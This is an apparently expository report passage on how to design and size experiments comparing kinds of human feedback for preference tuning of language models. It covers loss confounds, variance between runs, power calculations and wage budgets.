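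A comparison of different forms of feedback may also be unable to hold the loss fixed, because a loss that suits one form may not accept another. The Bradley–Terry loss needs a winner and a loser, so it can't use a single mark of 7 out of 10, and a squared-error loss on predicted marks can't use a bare choice between two answers. *RLHF-Blender* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2023), a tool for running experiments on human feedback, therefore lets the developer choose a loss to fit the feedback.

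Researchers could convert marks to choices between answers and use the same loss for both kinds of feedback. This would test whether people order answers better by marking them or by comparing them, but it discards the size of the difference between marks. If each kind of feedback keeps its own loss, the study compares two complete methods. A developer might want that comparison, but it can't show how much of any difference comes from the judgements rather than the loss.

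The loss can affect the results considerably. Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same pairs with eight losses. The four losses that compared the chosen answer with the rejected one produced models that scored between 19.0 and 21.5 on Arena Hard. The four that raised the chosen answer and lowered the rejected one independently produced models that scored between 13.5 and 17.3. If a study used an independent loss for thumbs-up and thumbs-down verdicts on single answers, and compared the result with DPO on choices, the model trained on choices might score higher even if the judgements were equally informative. Running both kinds of loss on the choices would show roughly how much difference the loss makes.

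A shared probability model offers another way out. In an approach that *RLHF-Blender* discusses, every piece of feedback counts as a choice from a set of options:

$$P(\text{judge chooses } c) = \frac{e^{\lambda r(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\lambda r(c')}}$$

Here $r(c)$ is the reward for option $c$, and $\lambda$ is the judge's reliability. With two answers, this is the Bradley–Terry model. A sample answer that a person writes counts as a choice from everything the person could have written. All forms of feedback can then share one objective, but the researchers have to guess which options the person considered, and a poor guess could put one form at a disadvantage.

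### Would another algorithm give the same result?

Even if every control works, the result may hold for one algorithm only. *PrefMoE* compared reward models on six simulated walking and running tasks, first with ordinary crowd labels and then after reversing the labels on a further 30% of pairs, leaving out ties:

| Reward model | Score with crowd labels | Score after more errors |
|---|---|---|
| Uses every label and looks at whole clips | 77.4 | 57.0 |
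| Screens suspicious labels and scores single moments | 67.3 | 59.8 |

The extra errors cause a 20-point drop with the first reward model and a 7.5-point drop with the second. Paying for more accurate judges looks like an excellent investment with the first model. The two models differ in more than the screening, so the table doesn't show why the drop is smaller with the second, but it does show that the value of accurate labels can depend heavily on the reward model trained on them.

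Policy size can have a similar effect. Gorbatovski and colleagues found a clear gap between the two groups of losses at 8 billion parameters, but mixed results at 3 billion. They also used only stored pairs, and caution that their conclusions may not hold when the policy keeps generating new answers. Gao and colleagues found that a 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from the same reward model than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, presumably because the larger policy started out better. A difference between two kinds of feedback might also shrink in a stronger model.

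Researchers can test whether the result depends on the algorithm by repeating the main comparison with a second algorithm, such as PPO after DPO. They should compare the two kinds of feedback within each algorithm. If ten-minute judges come out ahead under both, the choice of algorithm is much less likely to explain the result. Researchers should not match the two algorithms by KL distance. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL distance than picking the best of several answers to reach a similar result. Some changes to a policy also increase the distance without affecting quality.

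### Checking the list

*RLHF-Blender* lists six influences on the quality of feedback. Its authors think that experiments with people can separate the first three in the table below, but can measure the other three only partly, because they are tangled up with everything else. Applied to the time experiment, the list exposes some gaps:

| Influence | How the time experiment handles it |
|---|---|
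| Form of the feedback | Everyone chooses between two answers |
| Task | Everyone judges the same prompts and pairs |
| Stage of training | The first round covers only the starting policy's answers |
| Judge's personality | Random assignment balances it on average |
| Judge's knowledge | Random assignment balances it, but the result may not apply to specialists |
| Mental demand | It changes along with the time limit |

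A one-round study is limited because it covers only one stage of training. Giving raters extra time may make little difference while the policy writes obviously flawed answers, but may matter more once the errors are subtle. Researchers could test this by including pairs from a stronger model in both conditions.

Mental demand is harder to hold fixed, because ten minutes of checking may tire people more than two minutes of reading. The ten-minute judges must either see fewer pairs per session than the two-minute judges or work five times as long. Sessions of equal length are closer to how a developer would employ people. Short sessions for both groups would come closer to measuring the effect of time without the effect of tiredness.

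Metz and colleagues' later framework adds the interface and earlier feedback to these influences. Nobody can vary all of them in one study. *RLHF-Blender* suggests treating a judge's reliability as a weighted sum of contributions from each influence. To estimate one contribution, researchers would fix that influence and average over all the others, which it describes as generally infeasible. Three levels for each of the six influences in the table would give 729 combinations. A simple sum would also miss interactions. For example, extra time might help specialists more than other judges because specialists know what to check. A researcher who suspects that interaction could randomly assign both specialists and crowdworkers to the two time limits, which takes four groups of judges instead of two.

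## How large would such a study be?

A study of specialists and crowdworkers under two time limits can also test the effect of requiring written reasons. If half of each of the four groups must write a reason for every verdict, the study has eight groups and covers three properties of feedback. The sizes and wages in this design are invented, but published figures can replace or check some of them.

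### Eight sets of verdicts

Each group judges the same 5,000 pairs of answers, which takes 40,000 judgements. Half of these take two minutes and half take ten, so the total is 4,000 hours. If crowdworkers earn $15 an hour and specialists $40, one set of 5,000 verdicts costs:

| | Two minutes each | Ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | $2,500 | $12,500 |
| Specialists | $6,667 | $33,333 |

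The study needs to collect each set twice, once with written reasons and once without, which brings total wages to $110,000. About 60% of that goes to the specialists who are given ten minutes.

The average is $2.75 per judgement. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates $1.30 to $1.55 for crowdworkers' labour, and Liu and colleagues report costs of $0.10 to $0.70 for judgements that took ten seconds to five minutes. But the hourly wages may be too low. The vendor that Zhang and colleagues used for Community Alignment set rates of $28 to $90 an hour, depending on education and country. Paying crowdworkers $28 and specialists $90 would raise the bill to $236,000. Lawyers could cost even more, since those hired through a data company for *JudgmentBench* (2026) typically earned $100 to $150 an hour.

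The budget also assumes that judges can write their reasons within the two-minute limit. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), a plain judgement took just under a minute, and explaining it aloud afterwards took about five minutes more. With only two minutes, a judge would have to write very little or skip some of the reading. Allowing five extra minutes for each of the 20,000 explained judgements would add about $46,000, but then the groups that write reasons would spend longer on each pair than the other groups.

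Even 5,000 pairs may be too few. Banerjee and colleagues tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model, which had not learned to follow instructions, on human comparisons of summaries. The model's win rate against reference summaries was 41% before tuning, 20% after 230 pairs, 31% after 3,000, 42% after 6,000 and 52% after 10,000. With a model like this, a study that stopped at 5,000 pairs might compare eight policies that were all slightly worse than the starting model. A model that already follows instructions may respond differently, and a pilot run on existing data could check this before anyone pays for 40,000 verdicts. Using 10,000 pairs would double the wages to $220,000.

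### How many evaluations?

After tuning, new judges compare each policy's answers with those of a fixed reference model, chosen so that the win rates are near 50%. Suppose the smallest difference worth finding is 3 points, such as 50% against 53%. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting it (the study's power) and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of evaluation judgements on each side is

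$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two win rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and the 80%. This gives about 4,350 per side, or 8,700 in all.

To test the time limit, the researchers pool the four ten-minute conditions and compare them with the four two-minute conditions pooled, so each condition needs only about 1,090 evaluations. They can regroup the same 8,700 evaluations to compare specialists with crowdworkers, and reasons with no reasons. This is the main advantage of crossing the properties, since three separate experiments would need 8,700 evaluations each. If the evaluators have the same mix of wages and time limits as the training judges, the evaluations cost about $24,000.

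In a similar example, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calculates that only 969 questions are needed to detect a difference of 3 points. Fewer are needed because the questions have graded scores, which are less noisy than a single win or loss, and because both models answer the same questions, which partly cancels differences in difficulty. The paper has the variance falling by a third, but its stated assumptions halve it, so about 730 questions would be enough. Researchers rarely do such calculations for human evaluations. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) surveyed papers from a 2019 language-processing conference and found only one that had used a power analysis to choose its sample size.

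### Training runs vary too

The 8,700 figure would be right if training on the same verdicts always produced the same policy. In practice the result also depends on the random seed, which sets the order of the data and sometimes the starting values of new parameters. If win rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ points, the smallest difference the study can reliably detect is about

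$$2.8\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{R} + \frac{2 \times 50^2}{n}}$$

where $R$ is the number of runs on each side and 50 is the standard deviation, in points, of a single win-or-loss verdict. With one run per condition, $R$ is 4. If $\sigma$ is 1.5, the study can detect 4.2 points with one run per condition and 3.3 with five. To get back to 3 points with five runs, it would need about 10,800 evaluations.

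More evaluations can't replace more runs, because they shrink only the second term. A million judgements would measure very precisely how good one policy is, but not how good policies trained on that kind of feedback usually are. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) illustrates this on a different task. With a single training run at each size, enlarging the training set from 2,000 to 2,348 examples brought an improvement whose confidence interval excluded zero. When the researchers retrained with three new seeds, the average scores at all four training-set sizes were almost identical.

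The 1.5 points are an assumption, and published figures vary widely. The closest match is *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026), which tuned a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO using four seeds. Its win rate was 95.7% with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, or 92.4% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points after adjusting for length. Win rates near 100% have little room to vary, so these standard deviations understate the variation to expect near 50%. There, the same variation in the gap between Bradley–Terry scores would move the win rate by 2.4 points, or 1.8 points using the length-adjusted figures.

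Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers gives similar or smaller standard deviations. They were below 1.6 points for the research agents in *DAGent* (2026). For code in *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), they were 0.7 to 1.0 points at 7 billion parameters and below 0.5 at 32 billion. But *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) trained one model three times on the same example answers and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4. With only three runs, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7.

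The choice of $\sigma$ matters a great deal when there is only one run per condition:

| Standard deviation between runs | One run per condition | Five runs per condition | One run, unlimited evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.5 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| 2.4 | 5.6 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| 4.4 | 9.2 | 4.9 | 8.7 |

The first, second and last columns of results assume the same eight conditions, and the first two use 8,700 evaluations.

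A standard deviation can also hide occasional failures. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) repeated the summarisation work of Stiennon and colleagues with four seeds at each of three model sizes. Reward-model accuracy had standard deviations of only 0.2 to 0.4 points. Yet two of the 1-billion-parameter policies over-optimised so badly that they ran their words together without spaces, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. If one condition had both failures, researchers could learn almost nothing about its judges from its average. They should therefore publish every run and decide before training how to treat a collapse.

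Two kinds of feedback will usually differ in their effects by much less than tuning differs from no tuning. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), DPO raised a score for explanations by 0.089 on average over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.010. Run-to-run variation of that size is small relative to the whole effect of tuning, but it could obscure the difference between two kinds of feedback.

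New seeds also don't capture differences between judges, because every run in a condition learns from the same people. If five specialists supplied most of the verdicts, another five might have produced a different policy. The researchers could draw a new random sample of judges, with replacement, before each run and train on their verdicts, so that the spread between runs includes some of the variation between judges. This works only if each condition has many judges, which is a reason to hire 100 people for a few hours each instead of five for several weeks.

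### Interactions and repeated judges

Suppose the researchers also want to know whether extra time helps specialists more than crowdworkers. They have to estimate the benefit of time in each group and subtract one from the other:

$$(\text{specialists}_{10} - \text{specialists}_{2}) - (\text{crowd}_{10} - \text{crowd}_{2})$$

Each of the four averages in the interaction uses a quarter of the data, while the overall effect of time compares two halves. An average over a quarter of the data has twice the variance of an average over half, so the four variances add up to four times the sum of the two. The interaction's margin of error is therefore twice as large, and reducing it to the same size takes four times the sample. The study would need 34,800 evaluations instead of 8,700, and 20 runs per condition instead of five, or 160 runs in all. If the interaction were only 1.5 points, these numbers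 would quadruple again.

These totals treat every judgement as independent, but evaluators make many judgements each and bring the same tastes to all of them. A common approximation multiplies the required sample by

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of judgements per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between judgements by the same person. With 50 judgements each and a correlation of just 0.02, the requirement almost doubles. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, resampled real toxicity ratings to see how many it would take to tell two simulated models apart. On several measures, including accuracy, the number rose from 500 to 2,500 once they allowed for the same people rating whole batches of comments.

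Giving every evaluator the same number of answers from each of the eight conditions would reduce this problem, because someone who dislikes the reference model's style would then favour every condition equally. Only tastes that bear on the difference being tested, such as how much a person minds a factual error, would still matter.

Judgements about the same prompt are correlated too. Miller found that allowing for related questions made the standard error on one reading test three times as large, so the test would need nine times as many questions for the same precision. If the evaluators judged the same 100 prompts many times, the researchers would learn much more about those prompts than about new ones.

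Studies disagree somewhat about whether to use a fixed number of judgements on more items or on more ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) got more stable rankings from judging many items once than from judging half as many twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 ratings per item could make results more reproducible. The purpose of the ratings may explain the difference. Pandita and colleagues found that measures that compare the whole spread of opinion often needed 40 or more ratings per item, while accuracy on the toxicity data needed only one. An average win rate is closer to accuracy, so about 1,090 different prompts, each answered by all eight policies, would be a sensible choice.

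### Is that expensive?

With five runs per condition and 10,800 evaluations, wages come to about $140,000. Computing adds little at this scale. Banerjee and colleagues used 9,650 GPU-hours for well over 100 training runs on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. At an assumed $1 per GPU-hour, that would cost under $10,000.

The total of about $150,000 is less than a third of the $500,000 that Lambert gives for a smaller vendor contract. The vendor's price presumably includes recruitment, management and profit as well as wages, but even if such costs doubled the study's budget, it would still be cheaper than the contract. Lambert also thinks developers probably spend millions of dollars on preference data that never reaches a final model. The study therefore looks affordable for a developer that buys data regularly, but most university groups would struggle to pay for it. Testing for interactions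 would add about $100,000 in evaluations alone.

One way to save money is to collect only four of the eight sets of verdicts:

| Judges | Time | Written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | Ten minutes | Yes |
| Specialists | Two minutes | No |
| Crowdworkers | Ten minutes | No |
| Crowdworkers | Two minutes | Yes |

Each option still appears twice, and the training verdicts cost $55,000 instead of $110,000. But the design can no longer separate the effect of each property from the interaction of the other two. If writing reasons helped only people who had ten minutes, the only condition to benefit would be one that used specialists, so the improvement would look like an effect of using specialists.

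A staged study could cost even less. The first stage could simulate errors to estimate how much the verdicts would have to improve for the difference to matter. All eight groups would then judge 300 pairs for which the better answer is already known, for $6,600. If accuracy is between 75% and 80%, this second stage could detect a difference of about 5 percentage points for each property, before allowing for judges who rate more than one pair.

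The researchers would then tune policies only for the property that changed accuracy most. If that was time, two sets of 5,000 crowd verdicts would cost $15,000. They could train ten policies on each set and have evaluators compare the two kinds of policy directly, without a reference model. Direct comparison needs fewer evaluations because it avoids adding the noise of two separate contests. With $\sigma$ at 1.5, 4,400 evaluations would be enough to detect a difference of 2.8 points and would cost about $12,000. The whole staged study would cost about $34,000 in wages, a quarter of the full version.

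In exchange, it would test only one property on tuned policies, and only with crowdworkers, so the result might not hold for specialists. The first stage could also discard a property too early, either because its effect on accuracy was below 5 points or because it changed something that pairs with known answers don't measure, such as tone.
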